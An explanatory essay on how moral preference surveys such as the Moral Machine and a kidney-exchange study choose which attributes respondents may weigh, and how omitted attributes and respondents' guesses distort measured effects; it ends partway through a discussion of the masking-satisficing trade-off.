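# What moral preference surveys leave out, and the value judgments this hides

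## How moral preferences are collected and where the designer decides

Moral preference elicitation means collecting people's judgments about what ought to be done, usually by having them choose between described options, so that researchers can summarise or model those judgments. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and partner institutions opened in June 2016. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail and somebody has to die. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The team asked the public because, they argued, any agreement among ethicists on how the cars should behave would be useless if citizens rejected it and avoided the cars.

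Each visitor saw two drawings of the same accident, one in which the car stayed on course and killed one group, and one in which it swerved and killed another. In one dilemma, the car could kill either its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy) or two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. A button opened a written description of the characters, but by default people judged from the pictures.

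The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, gender, physical fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

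Each of these factors is an attribute, a feature of an option that the designer varies and respondents can consider. An attribute takes one of several levels, which for legality were crossing on green, crossing on red, and no signal. A profile is a full set of levels describing one option, such as three elderly pedestrians, crossing illegally, who die if the car stays on course. A scenario consists of two profiles, the setting, and the decision to be made. The Moral Machine used a forced choice, meaning that visitors had to pick one of the two outcomes.

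A conjoint experiment is a survey that varies several attributes at random at the same time and estimates from people's choices how much each one matters. Marketing researchers have used the technique since the early 1970s to learn what customers want, and political scientists later took it up to study voters. It can separate the effects of attributes that usually occur together. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) gives the example of an experiment in which two versions of a news story about an immigrant differ in the immigrant's face, name and country of origin. If readers react differently to the two versions, researchers can't tell which difference was responsible. Varying each attribute independently solves that problem, but only for the attributes the designer included.

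The usual summary of such data is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. It measures how much changing one attribute changes the probability that respondents choose an option, averaged over the respondents and over the survey's distribution of the other attributes. Suppose respondents decide which of two patients should get the last hospital bed, and the patients differ only in age (30 or 70) and in whether they smoke. Respondents choose the 30-year-old non-smoker 80% of the time and the 70-year-old non-smoker 50% of the time, a gap of 30 points. Among smokers the figures are 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points. If half the patients in the survey smoke, the AMCE of being 30 rather than 70 is the average of the two gaps, 20 points or 0.20. This result depends on the survey's design, because the gap among non-smokers would have counted for more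 if the designer had made smokers rare.

Averaging also lets the method work with a limited number of responses. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of presidential candidates with ten attributes and more than 200,000 possible profiles. The 503 respondents judged 15,090 profiles, far too few to compare particular candidates but enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute.

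For the Moral Machine, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the nine worldwide effects:

| Attribute | Users favoured | Over | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | pets | 0.58 |
| Number | more lives | fewer lives | 0.51 |
| Age | the young | the elderly | 0.49 |
| Legality | lawful pedestrians | jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Social status | higher status | lower status | 0.35 |
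| Fitness | the fit | the less fit | 0.16 |
| Gender | women | men | 0.12 |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians | passengers | 0.10 |
| Intervention | staying on course | swerving | 0.06 |

In a dilemma between a younger and an older group, exactly one group survives, so a gap of 0.49 means that users spared the younger group about three times in four. The gap doesn't show whether three quarters of users always spared the younger group or nearly all users did so most of the time.

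### The designer's seven decisions

Every figure in the table depends on decisions by the people who built the site. These decisions come in a fairly fixed order, and the team could have chosen differently at each step.

The designer first chooses which attributes to vary. Awad and colleagues could have included a relationship between the respondent and the characters, but they left it out because, they explain, their earlier work had not found a strong effect. As a result, nobody had to choose between a stranger and their own child. The designer then chooses the levels of each attribute. In the published analysis, "social status" compares executives with homeless people. A comparison of executives with cleaners would also have been labelled "social status", but might well have produced a different number.

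The designer then builds the scenarios. In the dilemmas that produced the Moral Machine's data, someone was always certain to die. The site also had icons for injury and for an unknown fate, which visitors could use when designing their own dilemmas, but the team left them out of the ones used to collect data.

Visitors could choose only between the two outcomes, though a third button could have let them say that the car should treat both groups alike. The question on the screen was what the car "should" do, but Awad and colleagues elsewhere describe the task as picking the outcome one finds preferable or most acceptable. These are different questions, because a person may find an outcome acceptable without thinking that the car ought to bring it about. The designers could just as easily have asked, "Which outcome is more acceptable?"

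The respondents were self-selected. Among those who filled in an optional questionnaire, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The team could instead have surveyed representative samples in a dozen countries, but would have lost the worldwide reach. Finally, the team pooled all respondents' decisions to calculate the worldwide figures, so countries with more visitors count for more. It could have given every country the same weight.

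### When a design decision is a value judgment

Some design questions are not moral and can be settled by collecting more responses. For example, the side of the screen on which an outcome appears might sway people, so the team randomised it and checked whether it mattered.

A design decision is a value judgment when collecting more data of the same kind cannot settle it and the choice favours one moral view over another. A designer may choose the colour of the car by taste, but this is not a value judgment because the colour favours no moral view.

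Social status meets both conditions. Another forty million decisions would measure more precisely how strongly respondents favor sparing executives, but they could not show whether a survey about who should live ought to offer status as a reason. Offering it is not neutral either. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which issued the first official guidelines for such accidents in 2017, ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Someone who shares that view still faces eight dilemmas out of thirteen in each Moral Machine session that contrast people by age, gender, fitness or status.

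Awad and colleagues reply that respondents did not have to use all nine attributes and could follow a rule as simple as always letting the car go straight on. They are right that including an attribute does not dictate the result, since people who ignore status pull its effect towards zero. But an effect near zero doesn't show whether respondents are indifferent to status or believe it must never count. Respondents also cannot express a view on an attribute that the designer left out.

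A similar situation arises in the science of well-being. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a "mixed claim" when it states a causal or statistical relation but defines at least one of its variables using a value judgment. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can't test this until they decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or good functioning. Their decision can change the finding. Research on income, for example, has found that more money improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

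Calling a gap in click rates a "moral preference" also assumes that a moral view consists of weights attached to features of the victims. A person who thinks in terms of rights or duties may not recognise their own view in that description.

One could try to avoid the problem by making the claim conditional, as in "if a moral preference is this gap, then people prefer the young". Alexandrova takes this move from the philosopher Ernest Nagel and replies that somebody still has to choose what goes after the "if". She does not want researchers to give up mixed claims, but she worries that they will impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or fail to notice that they have chosen one. She also holds that facts can inform the choice. For example, psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what institutions do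 to orphans. This is why the test above includes the words "of the same kind". Interviews in which people explain their reasons might persuade a designer to add or drop an attribute, but more clicks on the old list would not.

Values also enter because researchers can be wrong. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas discusses inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. When errors have consequences, somebody has to decide which error is worse. Her examples come from animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer. A strict threshold for statistical significance makes researchers less likely to blame a harmless chemical but more likely to clear a harmful one. With the same test and number of animals, they cannot reduce both errors at once.

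Douglas finds that researchers make such choices when they select methods and interpret data, well before they reach a conclusion. The Moral Machine team made one when they required at least 100 respondents from each country they compared. A lower minimum would have included more small countries, but at the risk of crediting a nation with a preference that a few dozen visitors happened to share. Douglas disagrees with philosophers who would leave the weighing of consequences to whoever applies the research, because those people never see many of the risks the researchers took.

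A larger sample reduces the risk of a chance error but does not improve a survey's definitions. The Moral Machine's sample was so large that its age effect of 0.49 has a standard error of 0.0008. Even with ten times as many visitors, "social status" would have had the same definition.

### What cost explains

Much of a survey's design does depend on money, time and respondents' patience. Combining a dozen preferences yields millions of possible scenarios, and Awad and colleagues think that testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible. Respondents also tire, and too many attributes may lead them to satisfice, that is, to settle for an acceptable answer without weighing all the information. How soon this happens can be measured, so others can check a designer's claim that there was no room for another attribute. Bansak and colleagues report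 that people on common online panels completed as many as 30 choice tasks without a detectable drop in quality, and they think such people can handle more attributes than the ten in their own study.

Only a limited number of attributes fit on the screen, so the designer has to choose which to include. The designer could have used the space for physical fitness to show whether a victim has young children instead, and preferring one to the other is a value judgment.

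Treating deaths as certain is both a practical and a moral choice. Awad and colleagues call the assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable, which is plausible, since every added level of probability would multiply the scenarios. But some people think that what matters is sharing risk fairly, for instance by never exposing a bystander to more danger than a passenger who chose to ride. Their view can't be applied to scenarios where every death is certain, because there is no risk to share.

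### Description and standard

People use these numbers to support descriptive claims about what a group in fact values, such as that one country cares more than another about sparing the young, and normative claims about what ought to be done, such as that cars should spare children first. Both kinds of claim need further argument, because the AMCE for age only summarizes what visitors to one website chose in the scenarios they were shown.

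Awad and colleagues had both descriptive and normative uses in mind. They caution that their sample may not be representative, so policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. They also suggest that rules for machines could be built on the three strongest preferences, or that policymakers should at least consider them. They note that the preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German rule, but they do not say that the rule must change. In their view, a government that gives children no priority should expect to have to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

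Critics have nonetheless read the project as an attempt to settle ethics by vote. The philosopher John Harris objected that majorities are not necessarily right. In reply, Paulo and colleagues cite Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the project team, who explained that the poll was never meant to decide what ought to be done, all things considered.

How accurately a survey measures people's views is a separate question from what cars should do. A population's views might be a bad guide even if the survey measured them exactly, and a rule to spare the young might be right even if the survey that suggested it measured respondents' views inaccurately.

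## Choosing which attributes respondents may weigh

Researchers have no accurate rules for choosing attributes, according to *Patients' preferences for primary health care*, a review of choice experiments. They use five main methods, and many studies combine several.

The designer can simply choose the attributes, as the Moral Machine team did. This is quick and works well when a study concerns a particular policy whose features are already known, but a designer can't include an attribute that never occurred to them. Health economists have written a good deal about this problem because they use conjoint experiments, which they call discrete choice experiments, to find out what patients want. Helter and Boehler (2016), in *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, quote one group's warning that if a team leaves out important attributes because it didn't think they mattered,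 its results may be biased or even useless for policy. Reading the literature first helps, but *Developing attributes and attribute-levels for a discrete choice experiment*, on health insurance in rural Malawi, argues that researchers also need to talk to the local population. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* used separate lists for India and Nigeria, whereas the Moral Machine used one list for the whole world.

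Law or an ethical code can rule out some attributes before the designer begins. For example, if the Moral Machine team had followed the German commission's ban on personal features, it would have dropped four of its nine attributes. Such exclusions protect people from having a majority decide whether their sex or religion should count against them. But laws differ between countries, and they cover only the characteristics that legislators have thought to protect. Excluding an attribute also stops researchers from finding out what people think about it.

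Experts can choose the attributes instead. Unlike most survey respondents, a cancer specialist knows how likely a tumour is to return. Experts have less authority on social questions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which kidney specialists prioritised patients' health and preferred to leave social factors to policymakers. It also cites a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different policies for allocating organs, so it matters which experts the designer consults.

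Respondents can also propose attributes in their own words. This allows for attributes the designer overlooked, but people write down only what comes to mind, and somebody still has to turn their answers into a short list. *Using qualitative methods for attribute development for discrete choice experiments* (Coast, Al‐Janabi and colleagues, 2012) describes how hard it is to condense complex interviews into a few precise terms. Respondents can instead vote on a given list, so that everyone judges every attribute, but then somebody else has chosen the list.

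The way researchers develop a survey's attributes affects which ones respondents can weigh. Helter and Boehler developed attributes in two ways for a survey about programmes against alcohol misuse. They held open discussions with 12 experts and five focus groups, and they also took 22 candidate attributes from the literature, which the experts commented on and the focus groups ranked. The open discussions led to nine attributes and the literature to six, with five in common. Only the open discussions brought up divorce, money problems and the use of other drugs.

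Health economists then remove attributes that don't suit the method. They keep an attribute only if people are willing to trade it against others and it isn't so important that it settles the choice alone. These criteria make sense when the question is how much extra waiting a patient would accept for fewer side effects. In a moral survey, they would remove attributes that some people treat as absolute. If nearly everyone refused to give a kidney to a patient who had bribed the hospital, a designer who followed these criteria would drop bribery from the survey.

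### Who should get a kidney

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is not a biological match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors so that each patient receives a compatible kidney from a stranger. Several countries use algorithms to find swaps. When two sets of swaps would help equally many patients, the algorithm needs a way to break the tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to base the tiebreaker on the public's moral views.

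The researchers began with an open question to keep their own views out of the list of attributes. In an online survey, 100 paid participants imagined that a country was writing a new policy on who should receive donated kidneys, then named four factors that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not.

The researchers still influenced the answers, because they gave age as an example. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), a thesis on the same study, reproduces both questions. In each, the team mentioned that some people might name age, and told participants who agreed to write "age" in one of the boxes. They chose age because people had often named it in informal trials and kidney policy already considers it to some extent, so they hoped the effect would be small. Using the example in both questions avoided an obvious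 push for or against age. But it probably made people mention age more often, and the team later selected attributes by number of mentions.

Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and settled their differences by discussion. They discarded nonsensical answers and factors that the existing algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. They also discarded categories that participants had named mainly as things to ignore. Eight remained:

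| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (length and quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Societal contribution | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude (mental readiness for surgery) | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three attributes, pointing to the sharp drop from 44 mentions to 18. The counts depend partly on how broad the researchers made each category. "Health, behavioural" includes exercise, diet, drinking and drugs. If the researchers had counted these separately, some might have ranked below dependents.

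Next, the team gave each attribute two levels. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, before their diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The younger patients were 30 rather than 20 because a heavy drinker of 20 would have been breaking American law, which might have swayed people. Three attributes with two levels each make eight profiles and 28 pairs. In a new group of 289 participants, each person judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices. The instructions told them that both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and could accept the kidney.

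The team used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into weights. The model gives each profile *i* a score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a respondent picks *i* over *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Chosen when shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94.0% | 1.000 |
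| 30 | rare | yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

For the top two profiles, the model predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%, of respondents will choose the patient without cancer. In Freedman's tables of raw counts, 258 of the 289 (89%) did. The fit is much worse in one case, where the scores imply that people would favour a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old with both a drinking history and cancer by about two to one. The counts were 138 for the older patient and 151 for the younger. Each score reflects how a profile did against all seven others, so the scores can mispredict how people choose between a particular pair.

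Freedman and colleagues then tested the scores in a simulated exchange. Their modified algorithm found the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney, then chose the solution of that size with the highest total score. Over 20 simulations of five years each, the standard and the modified algorithm both matched about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, but the modified one matched the top-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all the difference was among pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

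The team also replaced the scores with numbers that kept the same order but ran only from 1 down to 0.993. This changed who was matched very little. The matches depended mainly on how the profiles were ranked, so the choice of attributes matters more than the precise weights. Under the three attributes the team kept, a 30-year-old with four children and a 30-year-old with none receive the same score if their drinking and health are alike.

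Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. They write that a real exchange would require more levels per attribute and the involvement of patients, donors and medical staff. They add that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children.

### Other ways to cut the same list

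The table of mentions would have supported other lists. For example, the researchers could have kept every category that more people said should count than said should not. All eight categories pass this test because the researchers had already discarded those that would fail it.

One could instead drop any category with five or more objections, because nobody's chance of a kidney should depend on something that a noticeable minority considers wrong to use. This rule removes age, both health categories and dependents, and keeps criminal record, expected future, societal contribution and attitude. It would have removed every attribute used in the actual study, and the 289 participants would have chosen between patients with and without a criminal record.

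Neither rule is neutral. Keeping the attributes mentioned most often favours whatever comes readily to mind, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge may have been medical factors in a survey about transplants. Dropping attributes that people object to lets a small minority exclude them. It also disadvantages attributes that many people think of, which is partly why age drew the most objections. A third rule, ranking categories by the share of their mentions that were favourable, would put attitude first, with six out of six, although 94 participants may never have considered it.

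All three rules have the weakness of treating mentions as votes. Nine people's answers favoured counting criminal record and four opposed it. Freedman's thesis reports this as 69% of respondents in favour, but the figure is 69% of thirteen mentions, and nobody asked the other participants about it. The later paper more carefully suggests that perhaps 30 of the 100 would have said yes to a direct question. Keswani and colleagues did ask directly, and at least six of their twenty interviewees wanted serious crimes to count. That fits the guess, though the sample is tiny.

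The "ought not" column has another gap. If a hundred people each named four factors, they would give about 400 answers, but the eight categories account for only 37. Most of the rest presumably belonged to the categories the researchers discarded. Freedman and colleagues report that most participants did not find race acceptable, but they give no count.

### Why an attribute is missing

A designer may leave out an attribute because it is morally irrelevant. Freedman and colleagues give the example of shirt colour, which nobody thinks should affect who gets a kidney.

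An attribute can also be relevant but impermissible to use. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed accepted that obesity might affect how well a transplant works, but thought it unfair to hold it against patients whose weight was due to their genes or to poverty.

Including the attribute may also be impractical. Most of the health studies that Helter and Boehler reviewed suggest a limit of six or seven attributes, to avoid overburdening respondents. Freedman and colleagues had a tighter limit because every participant judged every pair. A fourth attribute with two levels would have raised the number of pairs from 28 to 120. They could have shown each participant a random selection of pairs instead, as conjoint experiments usually do, so this limit was partly a choice.

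It can be hard to tell whether people reject an attribute because they think it is irrelevant or because they think using it would be unfair. Nearly all the interviewees said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant, but the concern they raised was equity. Equity would be a reason not to use an attribute even if it predicted how long a transplant lasts.

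The kidney data have no column for shirt colour, race or dependents, so an algorithm that uses the scores ignores all three. A researcher who receives only the 8,092 choices cannot tell why each attribute is missing, but the reason affects what the designer should do next. Nobody needs to do anything about shirt colour. If dependents were left out for lack of room, a larger study should add them. If race was left out because using it would be wrong, the designer also needs to check whether it can still influence the choices through the remaining attributes, for instance because respondents guess a patient's race from them. Freedman and colleagues note that leaving race out stops the algorithm from learning to use it directly, but that more hidden forms of bias remain possible.

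### Asking everyone about every attribute

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, avoided the trouble with mentions by giving respondents a fixed list of ten features. They surveyed 576 people in the United States about a program that helps Florida judges decide which defendants to release on bail. The features came from the questionnaire behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. For each feature, respondents saw a sample question, such as "What were your usual grades in high school?", and rated how fair it was to use that information, on a seven-point scale.

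The paper reports in detail the answers of the 196 respondents from an online work platform. About 95% of them thought it fair to use the current charges and the defendant's own criminal record. Support fell to 68% for drug use and 62% for stability of work and housing. More than half called five of the ten features unfair: attitudes to crime, the safety of the neighbourhood, the criminal records of family and friends, social life, and education. A more representative sample of 380 people ranked the features similarly but agreed less with one another.

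Anti-discrimination law does not restrict the use of any of the ten features, so a designer who excluded only what the law forbids would have kept five that most of these respondents rejected. The survey also left out race and gender, which the law does restrict, so respondents could not vote on them.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked respondents why they judged a feature fair or unfair to use. They proposed eight considerations, including whether a feature is relevant, whether it can be measured reliably, whether it is private, whether the person chose it, and whether using it would harm protected groups. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance, for or against using a feature, in 74% of their answers. Fewer than 3% of respondents chose "other", although people may be inclined to pick from the reasons they are shown. The reasons matter because someone who calls the use of school grades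 "unfair" could mean that grades don't help predict reoffending, or that they do but courts still shouldn't use them.

A single statistical model used respondents' ratings on the eight considerations to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether they would call a feature fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason in similar ways about fairness and disagree mainly about the facts, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes someone more likely to break bail. If that is right, evidence could settle some disputes about which attributes to include. But people might adjust their view of the facts to suit their verdict on fairness. Ratings barely changed in a survey that left out the fairness question, which is some evidence against this, though respondents may have an opinion about fairness without being asked.

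### What people do with the attributes they accept

Keswani and colleagues asked twenty interviewees, all from the United States, which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. The interviewer then asked about whichever of nine listed features the person had not mentioned. Asking the open question first kept the list from influencing those answers, and the follow-up still obtained everyone's view of all nine features.

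The researchers based the first pair of patients on two features that the interviewee had just called relevant, so nobody had to weigh a feature they had rejected. But this makes the choices hard to average, because people answer different questions. The next two pairs were the same for everyone and included weekly working hours after the transplant, which most interviewees considered irrelevant and ignored.

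Interviewees who accepted the same attribute sometimes had different reasons for it. Some cared about past smoking and drinking because they wanted to know whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings bore some responsibility for their illness. Both groups would choose the light drinker in the study by Freedman and colleagues, so the resulting score doesn't show which reason people had. The difference matters because doctors could test whether past smoking and drinking predict how well patients look after a new kidney. If they don't, only the first group would have reason to change its mind.

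Half of the interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple scale. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Several gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, the range the interviewer had given for average life expectancy on dialysis.

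Such habits make the choice of levels as important as the choice of attributes. These people would appear not to care about dependents if a survey compared one child with two, but to care a great deal if it compared none with two. Similarly, two interviewees wanted to give lower priority only to patients who were much older than the rest. Because Freedman and colleagues used only the ages 30 and 70, they could not distinguish that view from a preference for younger patients at every age.

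Four of the twenty participants changed their minds as they talked. One had said that working hours should not matter, but after seeing a pair of patients began to treat working hours as a sign of how good a patient's life would be. People who vote on which attributes are relevant before seeing any cases may therefore reach a different view afterwards.

### Whether to ask about race, sex and status

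Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ask the Moral Machine team to imagine that their website had made visitors choose between killing Black people and killing white people. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray argue that the same goes for the attributes the website did include, such as gender, age and status.

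The comparison is strongest for gender and status. Keswani and colleagues' interviewees said that gender, like race, should not count, and many objected to judging patients by their contribution to society. Age is different because many people accept that it can matter, since the young have more years to lose. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of surveys, likewise reports that respondents considered it more unfair for an algorithm to use race or political affiliation than age or health. So a designer could consistently refuse to ask about race and still ask about age, but would need another argument for asking about status.

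One such argument is that asking about an attribute can expose a bias without endorsing it. In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues describe a page where Moral Machine users could state how much each attribute should matter. Users' choices between accidents had favoured people of high status, but on this page the most common answer was to treat high and low status equally. The team concluded that the choices may show an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. They could not have detected this possible bias if they had left status out.

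The choices alone could not show which preferences users endorsed. In the main results, status matters as much as obeying the traffic signal, but when users stated their views directly, they confirmed the preference for law-abiding pedestrians and not the one for high status. Including a suspect attribute is therefore easier to defend when the survey also asks people whether they want it to count, and when the designer can keep the result out of any rule for machines. Freedman's thesis similarly suggests that researchers could study how controversial attributes such as criminal record affect people's decisions without building them into the algorithm.

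Leaving race out of a survey can also hide the conditions under which people would accept its use. *Fairness Perceptions* describes a study in which respondents generally opposed including race and gender in software that assesses defendants before trial. Support rose substantially after the researchers explained that including them could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. The Moral Machine showed victims' gender and status but gave no purpose for which a car might use them, so its visitors couldn't express such conditions.

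## How a missing attribute changes the answers about the others

Participants in the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues weren't told whether a patient had children, but they could guess. Someone who reads that one patient is 30 and the other 70 may picture a parent of toddlers and a grandparent whose children are grown. If that affects their choice, the researchers will count the effect as a preference for the young.

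In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2021) use the term "masking" for when an attribute that respondents can see stands in for one that they can't. In their example, respondents who know only a candidate's party use it to guess the candidate's position on same-sex marriage, so party matters less once the survey states that position.

Masking occurs only if respondents believe that the missing attribute is correlated with a shown one and the missing attribute affects their choice when they can see it. People probably expect a 70-year-old to be more likely to wear glasses than a 30-year-old, but leaving out glasses causes no masking because nobody would give a kidney to someone for having good eyesight. Time on the waiting list could matter a great deal to respondents, but leaving it out would still cause no masking if they expect young and old patients to have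 waited equally long.

### A worked example

Take some invented numbers. When respondents know everything relevant about two patients, being 30 rather than 70 raises a patient's chance of being chosen by 0.20, and having dependent children raises it by 0.30. The two effects simply add up. Now a designer leaves dependents out, and respondents assume that 60% of the younger patients and 10% of the older ones have them. The measured effect of age is then

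0.20 + 0.30 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.35.

If the designer shows dependents and varies them independently of age, the measured effect is 0.20.

Both figures are valid estimates. Bansak and colleagues stress that a researcher who omits an attribute gets a correct answer to a different question. The 0.35 measures how much being 30 helps a patient when respondents know nothing about the patient's family, while the 0.20 measures how much age matters when respondents can see both patients' family situations.

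The figure a hospital should use for youth depends on what it knows about its patients. If its records include dependents, it should give 0.20 for youth and 0.30 for dependents. A hospital that gave 0.35 for youth and added 0.30 for dependents would count the dependents twice.

If the hospital knows only age, the 0.35 includes the priority respondents wanted to give parents, but distributes it poorly. Every 30-year-old gets 0.18 (0.30 × 0.6) for children, whether they have four or none, while a 70-year-old bringing up two grandchildren gets 0.03 (0.30 × 0.1). The figure also depends on respondents correctly guessing how many patients have dependents. If only 30% of the younger patients on the real waiting list had dependents, respondents' own priorities would justify an age effect of 0.26 (0.20 + 0.30 × (0.3 − 0.1)).

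Sometimes the larger figure is the right one. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* that many American cities leave party off the ballot in mayoral elections. Voters there guess a candidate's party from other details, so a survey meant to mimic such an election should leave party out too. A government that wants to predict the public's reaction to a headline about a car killing a pensioner may also want a figure that includes people's guesses. But someone who reads 0.35 as the value people place on youth itself overstates that value by three quarters.

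### What respondents fill in

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the condition that rules out such guesses. Let *Z* be the version of the description a respondent reads, 1 for a patient of 30 and 0 for a patient of 70. Let *B*ᵢ be what respondent *i* believes about everything the description doesn't mention. Information equivalence holds if

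*B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0) for every respondent *i*.

In the kidney example it fails, because respondents put the chance of dependents at 60% for one version and 10% for the other. Assigning the versions at random does not fix this, because it makes the two groups of respondents alike, but the patients they imagine can still differ. Only beliefs that could affect the choice matter, so the glasses are harmless.

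Dafoe and colleagues propose using a "realistic Bayesian" respondent to predict where the condition will fail. This respondent has roughly accurate beliefs about which features go together in the real world and revises them by the laws of probability. Democracies are more likely than other countries to be in Europe, so a realistic Bayesian who reads that a country is a democracy will think it more likely to be European. Designers can therefore look up real correlations in advance to see which guesses a description will prompt. Respondents who rely on stereotypes would also guess the missing details, but with different errors.

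The team tested this on 3,080 Americans in July 2015. They adapted an experiment by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks on whether people are less willing to attack democracies. Everyone read about a country within six months of having a nuclear bomb. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Respondents then guessed ten features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, including its wealth, religion and trade. In the plainest version, the label changed the average guess on all ten. People told it was a democracy thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, less likely to have large oil reserves, and more likely to be an American ally.

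Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They told some respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news. This made no noticeable difference.
- They stated the country's military strength, alliances and trade. This narrowed the gaps on alliances and trade and on related matters such as joint military exercises, but almost never closed them. The gaps in guesses about race, religion, wealth, region and oil stayed large.
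- They wrote a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president survives and so does the democracy. The path of a bullet reveals nothing about a country's religion, and this version produced by far the smallest gaps. It even did better on alliances and trade than the version that stated them outright.

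A conjoint experiment extends the second remedy by stating many attributes at once. This evidence suggests that it prevents most guessing about the listed attributes and closely related ones, but not about others.

The third remedy is hard to use in a moral survey, because chance doesn't decide whether a patient is 30 or 70. It would work for attributes that chance can decide, such as who was nearer the hospital when an organ arrived. But even an explicit lottery can fail. In another of the team's experiments, respondents imagined a firm that allotted free childcare places by lottery, and those told they had won still pictured a somewhat different firm from those told they had lost. The team suspects winners inferred that the firm offered many places and losers inferred that it offered few.

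Stating more details can also make the problem worse. If the story places the country in the Middle East, a Bayesian reader with realistic beliefs will draw a stronger conclusion about religion from the word "democracy", because democracy and religion are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole. Long lists of details also produce cases that are hard to picture. Dafoe and colleagues mention a Western European democracy that tries criminals under Sharia law, and a kidney survey could easily generate a 30-year-old with five grandchildren.

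As in the original finding, people were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions of the story. When information equivalence is violated, respondents' guesses about the missing attribute may explain an effect, but the designer still has to find out whether they do.

### Why not show everything

Showing respondents every attribute they might care about would prevent masking, but long lists encourage satisficing, in which tired respondents take shortcuts. Bansak and colleagues call this the masking-satisficing trade-off. In the simplest case they describe, respondents ignore the profiles in a share *p* of their choices, which shrinks every measured effect to (1 − *p*) times its true size.

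Measuring this is hard because an extra attribute gives respondents both more work and more information. If the effect of party falls when a survey also states a candidate's ideology, respondents may be tired, or they may have stopped using party to guess ideology. The team used a two-stage design to separate these explanations.

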